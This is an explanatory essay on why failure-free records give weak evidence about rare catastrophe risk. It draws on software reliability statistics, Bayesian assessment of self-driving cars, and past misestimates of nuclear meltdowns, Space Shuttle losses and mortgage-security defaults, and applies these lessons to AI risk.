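Aviation faced this problem decades before AI developers did. A common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one "catastrophic failure condition" in a billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure across 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They asked whether anyone could show that a computer program met the requirement before it was used in flight.

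Their calculation starts with an observer who has no prior opinion about the failure rate and watches the program run for a time *t*₀ without failure. The probability that it runs for a further time *t* without failure is then

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If *t* equals *t*₀, the answer is one half, so a program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours has an even chance of running perfectly for another 1,000. To have an even chance of a billion further hours, the observer must first see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years. Applied to AI, the formula gives a 26% chance of ten more years without a catastrophe after 3.57 years without one. This is a poor forecast, because nobody comes to AI with no opinion at all, but it shows that most of a more optimistic forecast has to come from something other than the record. Littlewood and Strigini similarly conclude that software testers who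 have only 1,000 hours and want an even chance of a million failure-free hours essentially have to believe the software is that reliable before they begin.

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion by a different method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They calculated how long a tester should expect to wait for a single failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait is 1.1 million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

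A popular way around the difficulty was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and have the aircraft follow the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours, and testers need to measure only the one-in-a-million rate. If the failures are not independent, Butler and Finelli calculate, the hourly failure probability could be anything up to about 1 in 100. In an experiment they cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict, since people who write programs separately still tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases.

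Testing cannot confirm independence even where it exists, as Butler and Finelli show. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, they would fail together about once in several billion hours, but suppose they actually do so once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failures, and the testers would conclude that the system is hundreds of times safer than it is. Testing can reveal gross dependence, but a test without joint failures does not rule out the rare dependence that matters. The estimate of a three-step cyberattack in the first section has the same weakness, as does any argument that several AI safeguards are unlikely to fail together.

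Littlewood and Strigini also explain why the traditional safety margin works poorly for software. Engineers over-build a structure because they can identify the stress on it and because its response changes fairly continuously as that stress increases. If it survives far more than its normal load, it will very probably survive the normal load too. Programs, however, tend to fail on particular, unobvious combinations of events. There is often no single stress to increase, and passing a severe test is poor evidence that a program will pass a mild but unfamiliar one.

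Eighteen years later, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) found the earlier paper's message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but testers had to trust the simulation and the program that judged the results. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times less often than the requirement two decades earlier for Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant. Littlewood and Strigini said that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required, and denied having set a fixed number. If they rewrote the earlier paper, they said, they would put more weight on confidence.

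### Starting from a belief

If the record is too short, an assessor can add what she knows from other sources. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, she starts with a complete probability distribution over all possible failure rates and updates it with the data. Few assessors can justify such a distribution, and when the data contain no failures, the answer depends heavily on the one they pick.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to self-driving cars. The assessor chooses an engineering goal, a very low failure rate *ε*, and states her confidence *θ* that the car already meets it. The method then searches all the distributions compatible with that one belief for the one that gives the least favourable answer. Suppose she wants to claim that the failure rate is no higher than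 *p*, a less demanding figure than *ε*. After *n* miles without a failure, her confidence in the claim is at least

*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

In the worst case behind this formula, the car's failure rate is either exactly *ε*, which just meets the goal, or slightly above *p*, which makes the claim false but is as hard as possible to detect.

Zhao and colleagues take American drivers' rate of about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles and ask how many fatality-free miles would show, with 95% confidence, that a self-driving car is at least as safe. The classical calculation behind the rule of three requires 275 million. Conservative Bayesian inference can reduce this by three-quarters, but only for someone who is already confident in the car before testing. It requires 69 million miles if that person is 90% confident that the car meets a goal of being 100 times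 safer than human drivers, and 476 million if they are 10% confident.

The formula gives a much less encouraging result for AI catastrophes. Suppose a government is 90% confident that the yearly risk is at most 1 in 10,000, and wants to be 95% confident that it is at most 1 in 1,000. It would need about 830 years without a catastrophe. Ten such years would raise its confidence in the 1 in 1,000 limit only from 90% to 90.08%. If it started out 50% rather than 90% confident in the 1 in 10,000 limit, it would need nearly 3,300 years, more than the rule of three requires.

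Whether the result is credible therefore depends on where the 90% comes from. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The best evidence would be historical data on what share of the systems that passed a similar verification proved safe over long use. Nobody has such data for AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe. A government could still base the 90% on expert opinion, but the formula's result would then be almost the same as that opinion.

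Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the worst case for one claim is not the worst case for another, so no single assumption is conservative for every purpose. For example, an assessor who works out the most cautious belief for "the failure rate is below *p*" and reuses it for "there will be no failure in the next million uses" may be too optimistic about the second claim.

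### Years, models or interactions?

All these calculations count trials, but it is unclear what a trial is for AI. People hold enormous numbers of conversations with AI systems, so one could count interactions instead of years. A billion interactions without a catastrophe would give a bound of three in a billion per interaction, which sounds reassuring.

But counting in smaller units does not lower the risk for society. If the next period contains another billion interactions, a rate of three in a billion means up to three catastrophes. The same holds for any unit, because the rule of three always gives a bound of three events for a future period with as many trials as the record. Counting interactions can even raise the bound. If AI use has doubled every year since March 2023 and does so again, next year will contain slightly more interactions than the whole record so far. The bound for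 that year is then 3.3 catastrophes, compared with 0.84 when counting by time.

The larger problem is that the interactions are not independent, because all copies of an AI model run on the same *weights*, the numerical settings that training produced. If the weights contain a flaw that only one unusual kind of request triggers, a billion people asking for recipes and spreadsheet help will not find it, but once somebody discovers the request, it may work on every copy. If a billion interactions fall into 1,000 kinds of situation, and the model behaves the same way throughout each kind, they amount to about 1,000 trials. The bound is then 0.3% per kind of situation, a million times higher than the bound per interaction. The situations are also not a random sample, since attackers look for ones that nobody has tried, and ordinary conversations rarely give an AI system a real opportunity to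 do catastrophic damage.

Published test results have a similar defect. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports that one OpenAI result counts repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic result counts tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each. Neither number can be used as a count of independent trials. When a developer reports a 0% failure rate without giving the number of attempts or explaining the rounding, readers cannot tell whether there were no failures or only a few.

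If tests may be dependent, a long record without failures can eventually reduce confidence in a system. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compares an assessor who assumes independent tests with one who allows for some doubt about it. At first their confidence in the software is almost the same. As failure-free tests accumulate, the first assessor approaches certainty, while the second becomes more confident for a time and then steadily less so. This is because an extremely long run of successes is somewhat unlikely even for a very reliable system if its tests are independent, and more likely if the tests all repeat the same easy case. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that with weak prior evidence, further successful runs can become futile. The result depends on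 taking the most cautious view at every step, so it does not mean that ordinary users should trust software less the longer it works.

Counting models is a compromise, since any two models at least differ in their weights. Littlewood and Strigini also have a formula for this case: if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer with no prior opinion should put the next attempt's probability of success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 20 successful models, this is 21/22, which leaves a 4.5% risk of failure for the next one. They count a product as a success only if it really meets its reliability requirement, and the absence of a catastrophe so far is weaker evidence than that. They also assume that the next product resembles the previous ones, which they think is probably optimistic even for ordinary software.

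Whatever the unit, the record needs the right details. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that should intervene when a self-driving car is about to do something dangerous. A log may record that the monitor erred but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. The paper shows that assessors who try to interpret such a log cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The public registers of software vulnerabilities that leave out AI's role are even less detailed.

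### When the system changes

A safety record is evidence about a particular system in the conditions where it operated. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of that evidence still counts after an update. Version A of a self-driving car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, just enough for the 95% claim above, and the company replaces it with version B. If an assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further testing. If she is 99% sure, B must drive about 19 million fatality-free miles of its own. If she is 80% sure, it must drive about 170 million, well over twice what A needed. The same figures apply if the same car moves to a new city.

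In this last result, the assessor seems to be worse off with the old record than without it because she had 90% confidence that version A met a very strict goal, but has only the weaker belief that version B is probably no worse than A. If her confidence in that comparison is 10% or less, the worst-case formula gives version B no credit, however far A has driven.

The assumption that a new version is no worse than the old one is much harder to defend for AI catastrophes than for ordinary products, where it is often fair because engineers change what was faulty and leave the rest alone. Developers train new AI models to be more capable, so a new model may succeed at dangerous tasks that its predecessor would have failed at. Better safeguards may outweigh this, but an assessor would need to show that they do. Conditions can also change while a model's weights stay the same, such as when a company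 connects it to email, a bank account or a laboratory. A clean record from a chatbot that could only produce text is weak evidence about the same model with control of a computer.

*Staged deployment* recovers some of the lost evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe a policy for self-driving cars in which the operator starts with limited use, to keep the total risk small, and expands as safe operation builds confidence. This also makes sense for AI if dangerous behaviour would show up at the small scale. It gives less protection against failures that arise only when millions of people use a system, or when the system has access to something worth attacking.

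### Catastrophes that leave no observers

For the most extreme events, there may be a further reason to distrust a clean record. Scientists use traces of past events to estimate how often natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nearby exploding stars happen. But if one of these had wiped out humanity or its ancestors, there would be no scientists to find the traces, so everyone who looks back sees a past without such an event, whether it is common or rare. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) conclude that people systematically underestimate the frequency of disasters that would leave no observers.

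Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects that conclusion. He accepts that nobody could discover that a catastrophe in their own past had permanently ended life on Earth. But he denies that this creates a selection bias like the survivorship bias that comes from judging investment funds only by those still open.

Suppose 1,000 worlds have a yearly extinction risk of 1% and another 1,000 have a risk of 10%. After ten years, about 904 of the first kind and 349 of the second still have inhabitants. All of these inhabitants see a clean record, as the shadow argument requires, but 72% of the inhabited worlds are low-risk. An inhabitant who does not know which kind she lives in therefore has good reason to think her world is probably low-risk. An ordinary calculation that ignores the shadow also gives 72%. She gets a different answer only if she does not count her own existence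 as evidence. A clean record is then certain under either hypothesis, so her probability of living in a low-risk world stays at 50%. Whether she may reason this way is a dispute about what people can infer from their own existence. The count does not settle it for every case, but it does put the burden of proof on those who would disregard survival as evidence.

The dispute over whether survival counts as evidence makes little practical difference to AI. A catastrophe that killed 50 people, or 50 million, would leave plenty of witnesses, so the absence of one is evidence on either view. For human extinction, the argument could at most cancel the evidence from 3.57 years without a catastrophe, and that evidence is weak. Someone who began with equal confidence in a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 100 would now assign the lower risk a probability of 50.8% if survival counts as evidence,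 and 50% if it does not.

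## How wrong have estimates of rare disasters been in other fields?

Experts in other industries have also had to estimate the probability of a disaster before it had ever happened, and in some of them it later did. The *error factor* is the frequency that experience suggests divided by the frequency the experts had estimated. A factor of ten means that the disaster was ten times as frequent as they thought. When there have been only two or three disasters, the factor is very uncertain, and it depends on which events people agree to count.

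### Reactor meltdowns

In 1972 a team of 60 people under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began to estimate the risk from American nuclear power plants. Its report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), put the probability of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Reactors of the type it studied had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. By the rule of three, that record excludes only a yearly risk above 1.5%, which is 300 times the team's figure, so the team had to rely on a model for its lower estimate.

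The team started from an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and drew an *event tree*, a diagram that branches according to whether each safety system works. For each safety system it drew a *fault tree*, which traces the system's failure back to the pumps, valves and operator errors that could cause it. The team had data on pumps and valves, so it could calculate the probability of each path to a core melt and add them up. It gave an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction for its accident probabilities, or a range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 for a core melt. It admitted that nobody could prove the list of accidents complete, but thought a missing one was unlikely to change the overall risk significantly.

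Earlier estimates of the risk of nuclear accidents were far less careful. A 1957 poll of experts put the probability of the worst kind of accident near one in a million per reactor-year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) reports that General Electric arrived at the same number in 1966 by reasoning that a catastrophe required three subsystems to fail, that each would fail once in a hundred years, and that the three probabilities could be multiplied.

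The NRC then asked outside scientists to review the Rasmussen study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. They were certain that the error bounds were too narrow, but could not say by how much. Their reasons included thin data, poor statistics and the difficulty of quantifying *common-cause failures*, in which one event disables several safety systems at once. Other features of the study biased the estimate upward. For example, it gave operators no credit for improvising, as workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had done during a fire in 1975. The reviewers still thought the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more.

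The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, argued that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high, and that if it was too low, it was by less than a factor of four. EPRI agreed, though, that the error bars were much too small. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article named after the study's report number, compared the estimate with the experience of civilian and naval reactors and also concluded that it could not be low by more than a factor of four.

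Six months after the Lewis review, in March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Chernobyl followed in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, count only these three accidents. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, add a 1967 accident at a British power reactor. Raju omits the British accident but includes two partial melts at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. The book chapter *General Conclusions* has the highest total.

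| Count | Melts | Reactor-years | One melt per | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin and colleagues | 3 | about 15,000 | 5,000 | 4 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 3,700 | 5 |
| Raju, Fukushima as one | 6 | 15,247 | 2,541 | 8 |
| Raju, Fukushima as three | 8 | 15,247 | 1,906 | 10 |
| *General Conclusions* | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 | 15 |

Three reactors melted down at Fukushima. Raju prefers to count them separately because all three contributed operating years to the total, while Rose and Sweeting count them once because the same tsunami caused all three meltdowns. The average number of meltdowns per reactor-year should include all three, but together they provide at most one independent piece of evidence about how reliable that average is. There is no authoritative public record to settle the other disagreements, so Ha-Duong and Journé (2014) had to reconstruct a list from the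 literature in *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies*.

Chance adds more uncertainty. Rose and Sweeting's 95% confidence interval runs from one melt in 1,442 reactor-years to one in 13,548, which puts the error factor between 1.5 and 14. The comparison is also somewhat unfair because Rasmussen's team studied only American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl was a different design. By Rose and Sweeting's figures, American reactors had run for 3,731 reactor-years by the end of 2011. If the estimate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years was right, the chance of at least one melt in that time was 17%, so Three Mile Island alone doesn't refute it.

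An average over the whole period may hide a higher early risk. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) found that the rate of costly accidents per reactor has fallen since the 1970s. Benjamin and colleagues note that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, which would mean the estimate was wrong by a factor of ten when the study came out. But a period that ends just after an accident overstates the rate, so ten is probably too high.

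Benjamin and colleagues attribute the Three Mile Island melt mainly to inadequate control-room instruments, which the 1975 calculation had not considered. At Chernobyl, the operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses of the time did not cover. Only Fukushima came from a recognised risk, and one melt in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the original estimate. If this classification is right, Rasmussen's team was roughly correct about the accidents in its model, and most of the error came from the ones it left out. But estimates for a recognised hazard can also be far too low if they treat failures as independent. The tsunami at Fukushima disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at once. Raju calculates that if each had an independent 10% chance of failing in a year, the chance of losing exactly 12 would be about one in 100 billion.

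The size of accidents was hard to predict too. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) reports that nuclear risk analyses predict a thin tail of losses, but recorded losses have a fat one. According to Wheatley and colleagues, Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the total damage from 174 nuclear accidents since 1946.

Manufacturers now quote much lower probabilities for their newer reactors. Westinghouse estimates about one core melt in two million reactor-years for its AP1000, roughly a thousandth of the average rate in Raju's preferred count. Raju argues that the accident record rules out such figures even if safety has improved exponentially. This is a strong reason to distrust the method behind them, but it doesn't give an error factor for the AP1000, because nearly all of the accident record comes from older designs.

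### The Space Shuttle

NASA's Space Shuttles flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. Challenger broke up after launch on the 25th flight, in January 1986, and Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in 2003. Richard Feynman wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, that NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight. At that rate, NASA could launch one every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100.

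Two shuttles were lost in 135 flights, a rate of 1 in 68. With so few losses, the 95% confidence interval for the average risk runs from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. The managers' estimate was therefore too low by a factor of about 1,500, or about 180 at the low end of the interval. The engineers' estimate was too low by a factor of 1.5, which chance could easily explain. But Feynman reported their figure after the Challenger accident, so hindsight may have helped them.

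The managers would have done better simply to start from the failure rate of earlier solid-fuel rockets. The launch range's safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. The Shuttle had two such rockets, so even then the risk from them alone would be nearly 1 in 50. NASA officials had rejected the comparison because the Shuttle carried people, which in their view made the probability of success "necessarily very close to 1.0".

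NASA officials also misused the idea of a safety margin. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the Shuttle's rockets. Before one of these seals failed on Challenger, hot gas had eroded rings on earlier flights, in one case to a third of the ring's radius. In a test, a ring had to be cut one full radius deep before it failed, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that there was no safety factor at all, because the rings were not designed to erode. An engineer who builds a bridge to carry three times its expected load has left room for surprises. If a beam then cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, something the engineer did not expect has already happened.

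Near the end of the programme, NASA recalculated the early risk using what it had learned in 30 years. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk fell almost tenfold over the whole programme, but hardly fell during the first 25 flights because NASA had not recognised its main causes. Benjamin and colleagues give Hamlin's figure for the first flight as 1 in 12. A news report copied on collectSPACE gives 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16. Compared with these figures, the managers' estimate was too low by a factor of about 10,000, and even the engineers' was too low by a factor of about ten.

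The recalculated risks may be somewhat too high. If the risk per flight was 1 in 9 and then 1 in 10, NASA should have expected to lose 2.6 Shuttles in the first 25 flights, but it lost one. The chance of completing the first 24 flights safely, as NASA did, would have been 7%. Analysts who know how two Shuttles were lost may give those causes too much weight.

To estimate how much of the risk a good analyst could have known beforehand, Benjamin and colleagues reran the calculation as if neither accident had happened. Just before Challenger, the true risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have shown. Before the 87th flight, with the lessons of Challenger absorbed, it was still three times as high. They also compared the failure rate of unmanned launchers' first flights with the part of that rate they could attribute to known causes. The ratio was about ten for the Soviet Soyuz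 family, which engineers developed in a great hurry, three for the American Atlas, and about one for Delta, which reused proven parts from an earlier rocket. Nobody had published these "known" risks as forecasts, so the ratios only show how much a careful forecast would have missed.

### Top-rated mortgage securities

Before 2008, rating agencies estimated the chance that investors in home loans would lose money. A mortgage security passes on the repayments from thousands of loans to investors. Investors in its top slice lose money only after losses have wiped out the lower slices, so agencies usually gave the top slice their best rating, AAA. Banks then pooled lower slices from many securities into *collateralised debt obligations*, or CDOs, divided these into slices again, and got AAA ratings for the new top slices.

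Nate Silver (2012), in *The Signal and the Noise*, reports that Standard & Poor's estimated a 0.12% chance that an AAA-rated collateralized debt obligation (CDO) would default within five years, but about 28% of these CDOs defaulted, over 230 times the estimated rate. Like banks' value-at-risk (VaR) models in the same crisis, the rating models relied on data from years when house prices had mostly risen, and they underestimated how many borrowers would default together.

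But hundreds of CDOs that failed in a single housing crash are closer to one observation than to hundreds. A default probability of 0.12% is an average over good times and bad. It could have been correct if a crash that ruins 28% of CDOs had a 0.43% chance in any five years, or about once in 1,200 years. That is hard to believe, since the United States also had a severe housing slump in the 1930s. If such a crash comes about once in 75 years, the average five-year default rate is nearly 1.9% and the error factor is about 16. This calculation is rough, but it shows how much the error factor shrinks if the analyst doesn't treat the crash years as typical.

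Ordinary mortgage securities did much better than CDOs. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, found that those with AAA ratings had lost an average of 2.3% by the end of 2013. This was bad for investments that were supposed to be almost riskless, but the rating agencies' most famous failure was with CDOs, where the same wrong assumption about joint defaults was applied twice.

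### Error bars that are too narrow

In all of these cases, somebody checked the estimate because a disaster had happened. Physics offers a fairer sample, because physicists publish error bars with their measurements and later researchers check them all with better instruments. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old measurements of quantities such as the speed of light with later values and found that the error bars had been too narrow. In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The accepted value is now 299,792.458, which differs from his by about four times his stated error. Physicists had no reason to prefer a low value, and they knew that others would check their work.

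Alexander Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, found that the frequency of large misses falls off roughly exponentially with their size, which is slower than a bell curve. If errors followed the bell curve, the true value would be more than three standard deviations from the estimate 0.3% of the time, and more than five away less than once in a million. In the simplest exponential curve, the probability of missing by more than *x* standard deviations is e^(−*x*), which is 5% for three and 0.7% for five. Forecasts of population and energy use had a worse record than measurements in physics.

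He proposed that analysts widen their error bars based on the track record of similar estimates. With the simple exponential curve, a 90% interval has to be 1.4 times as wide as the bell curve implies. When a probability's uncertainty is expressed as a factor, the widening applies to the logarithm, so the factor is raised to the power of 1.4. The Reactor Safety Study's factor of five would become 5^1.4, or 9.5, which covers all but the two highest counts of core melts. If error bars had to be four times as wide to match the track record, the factor would be 5^4, or 625.

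This correction has the advantage of not requiring anyone to know what went wrong. But it treats overestimates and underestimates alike, whereas a missing accident scenario can only make the estimate too low. It also can't be applied to an estimate without error bars, such as a bare "1 in 100,000".

### The estimates nobody remembers

Suppose 1,000 industries each estimate a 1% chance of disaster over some period, and all of them are right. About ten of them will have a disaster. Someone who looks only at those ten will compare the one disaster in each with the 0.01 that experts predicted, and conclude that experts underestimate the risk by a factor of 100.

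This effect could account for part of the nuclear record. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of three or more core melts in 15,000 reactor-years is about 4%, so about one in 25 technologies with a correct estimate would have a record this bad by luck. Rose and Sweeting count four melts, and the chance of four or more is about 0.7%. Luck does not explain the Shuttle managers' error. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of two losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million.

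Some estimates were accurate or too high. The engineers' 1 in 100 was close to the Shuttle's overall record, and an early outside analysis that Benjamin and colleagues cite put the risk at 1 in 35, about twice that record. But when experts overestimate the risk of a very rare disaster, there is usually no way to find out. If the true risk of a core melt in an American reactor had been 1 in 200,000 per reactor-year, the chance of no melt in 3,731 reactor-years would have been 98%. At the published 1 in 20,000, it was 83%. EPRI's claim that the estimate was 12 times too high was therefore nearly impossible to confirm from experience, whereas a single accident could show that an estimate was too low.

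Detailed engineering analyses seem to have understated the risk by a factor of about 3 to 15, though some may have been accurate. The true range is probably a little lower because of how the cases were selected. Errors by factors of hundreds or thousands came from people who multiplied probabilities as if failures were independent, or who disregarded the record of similar systems.

The range of 3 to 15 should not be treated as an upper limit on the error in AI estimates. Rasmussen's team had failure rates for pumps and valves, and a fixed design in which to trace their effects, yet most of its error probably came from accidents it had not modelled. Analysts of AI have no comparable data on components and understand the systems less well, so they could more easily miss a way for them to fail. However, the cases all concern experts who thought a disaster very unlikely, often while working for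 the organisation that ran the risk. They offer little guidance about an AI forecaster who starts from 10%. That estimate can be at most ten times too low, because a probability cannot exceed 100%, but there is no limit to how many times too high it can be.

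## Can one fixed multiplier cover the error in a very small probability?

A fixed safety factor works well in some fields. Aircraft designers have used the same factor since the 1930s, and toxicologists have used theirs since the 1950s. Both groups know roughly how large their errors are because they have seen them in many similar cases. Nobody has that experience with AI catastrophes. A very small probability can also need a far larger factor than a moderate probability does.

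### Where fixed factors work

An aircraft designer establishes the *limit load*, the greatest load the structure is expected to meet in service, and then makes the structure strong enough to bear 1.5 times that load. Nobody derived the 1.5 from a theory. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen report in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft* that the US Air Corps adopted it in 1930, at first only for loads on the tail. By 1934 it was a general requirement, partly because aircraft with an implied factor of about 1.5 were flying safely. Federal regulations now require it for airliners.

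How much protection a fixed safety factor gives depends on how quickly large loads become rare. Zipay and colleagues give a simple calculation in which loads follow a bell curve around zero. If the limit load is three standard deviations out, a load has about a 1 in 740 chance of exceeding it. With a safety factor of 1.5, the structure fails only at 4.5 standard deviations, and the chance of a load that large is about 1 in 294,000. The factor therefore makes failure about 400 times less likely.

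Loads above the limit do occur. In 1966, turbulence over the Japanese city of Gotemba broke up a Boeing 707. In 1979, a Boeing 727 fell 34,000 feet in about a minute but landed with everyone alive. Engineers also know how much weight the margin adds. Zipay and colleagues calculate that lowering the factor to 1.25 would save about 10% of an aircraft's structural weight.

The factor covers overloads, the bending they cause, and parts slightly thinner than the calculation assumed. Zipay and colleagues say it does not cover mistakes in the structural analysis. Some spacecraft engineers had come to believe that a structure with a factor of 2.0 did not need testing, which Zipay and colleagues call unacceptable. They argue that a larger factor can't make up for an engineer's misunderstanding of how a load travels through the structure. Tripling an AI catastrophe estimate because nobody can test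 the risk model is much the same mistake.

Toxicologists take the highest dose that causes no observable harm in animals and divide it by 100 to set a daily limit for people. According to *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013), the number was a guess. Two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration proposed it, and a committee of the United Nations' food and health agencies accepted it in the 1950s while calling it arbitrary. Later toxicologists reinterpreted it as two factors of ten multiplied together, one in case people are more sensitive than the test animals and the other in case some people are more sensitive than others.

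Researchers could then compare the guess with data. In one set of 198 substances, the harmless dose was typically 2.3 times as high for rats as for dogs, but for one substance in 20 it was at least 27 times as high. Several teams have combined such ratios to estimate how often a factor of 100 is too small. Their estimates range from under 5% of chemicals to nearly 40%, and Martin and colleagues calculate 15–20% from the analysis they trust most. The factor is less reliable than its reputation suggests, but toxicologists at least have data to test it against.

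The European Food Safety Authority still uses an uncertainty factor of 100. Its latest guidance, *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2026), recommends that an international group re-examine this factor, which is used worldwide. The guidance recommends a factor of two for the smaller step from a 90-day animal study to long-term exposure, based partly on a comparison of 2,200 rat studies on 436 pesticide ingredients.

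An earlier document from the same agency, *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, explains that if toxicologists know how much chemicals differ from one another, they can choose a factor that covers a stated share of them and apply it to a new chemical from the same population. *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, by Larsen and Raju, describes a similar method for structural engineers, which sets the factors from the actual spread of loads and strengths. (This Raju is a NASA engineer, not the author of the reactor counts.) For estimates of AI catastrophe risk, there are no past errors from which to work out the spread.

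### Losses with a fat tail

Suppose a company sets its reserve at the loss it expects to exceed once in 1,000 years, then triples the reserve to be safe. If losses follow a *power law*, a fat-tailed distribution with tail index *a*, tripling a loss divides the probability of exceeding it by 3^*a*. The tripled reserve therefore still meets the once-in-1,000-years standard if losses of every size are up to 3^*a* times as frequent as the company thought.

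| Tail index | Probability error covered by tripling the loss | Factor on the loss needed to cover a 15-fold probability error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 3 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 225 |

Detailed engineering analyses seem to have understated the probability of the disasters in the previous section by a factor of about fifteen at most. If the tail index is near three, as Danielsson and Zhou found for American shares, a bank's multiplier of three would cover such an error. If the index is one, the same multiplier would cover only a threefold error, and nobody knows the index for harm from AI.

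The analyst may also have the wrong index, and then the factor she needs depends on how far she extrapolates. Suppose she can reliably estimate from her records the loss that a company exceeds in one year out of ten, and she extrapolates from there with an index of three when the true index is two. The true one-in-1,000-year loss is then 2.2 times her figure, and the true one-in-a-million-year loss is 6.8 times her figure. A factor of three is enough only for losses no rarer than about one year in 7,300.

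### Errors measured in powers of ten

Many catastrophe estimates are probabilities rather than losses, so a fat tail does not make the multiplier more effective. Multiplying the probability by three covers at most a threefold error, so whether that is enough depends on how often the error is larger.

Analysts usually express errors in small probabilities as factors, such as "within a factor of ten either way". The matching statistical assumption is that the error is *lognormal*, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Suppose the standard deviation is one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. About two-thirds of true values then lie between a tenth of the estimate and ten times the estimate. On a bell curve, 95% of values lie below 1.645 standard deviations above the centre, so a multiplier that is large enough 95% of the time must be

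10^1.645 ≈ 44

A multiplier of three would be large enough only 68% of the time, and a multiplier of ten 84% of the time. For a multiplier of three to be large enough 95% of the time, the standard deviation could be no more than 0.29 orders of magnitude, which is a typical error of about a factor of two. Even the ratios between rats and dogs vary more than that, with a standard deviation of about 0.65 orders of magnitude if they are lognormal.

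The errors also accumulate when an analyst multiplies several uncertain inputs. Suppose there are three inputs, and the error in each has a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. If the errors are independent, the multiplier must be 27 to cover the combined error 95% of the time. If the errors all go in the same direction because the same optimistic expert supplied all three numbers, it must be nearly 300.

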